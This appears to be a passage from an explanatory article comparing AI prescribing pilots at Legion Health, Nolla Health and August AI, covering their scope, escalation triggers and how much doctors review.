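| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric medicines | Review before sending for the first 250 requests |
| Nolla Health | Issues first prescriptions for acne | Doctors review every case |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions | The AI refers cases that need a human |

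Legion's pilot has the most detailed published escalation rules. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* lists triggers including signs of self-harm or mania, pregnancy, severe side effects and worsening symptoms. Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. That may be quick enough for an unpleasant but not dangerous side effect. A patient who reports suicidal thoughts on a Friday evening needs a person much sooner, so the AI should also connect them to a crisis service immediately.

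Nolla's AI goes further than renewing prescriptions because it starts treatments, but its scope is much narrower. According to Mesko's *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (2026), it chooses from a fixed list of creams and other topical treatments and can't prescribe tablets. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. Acne creams are a safer place to test first prescriptions by AI than heart drugs, because a patient who gets the wrong cream will usually have time to stop using it.
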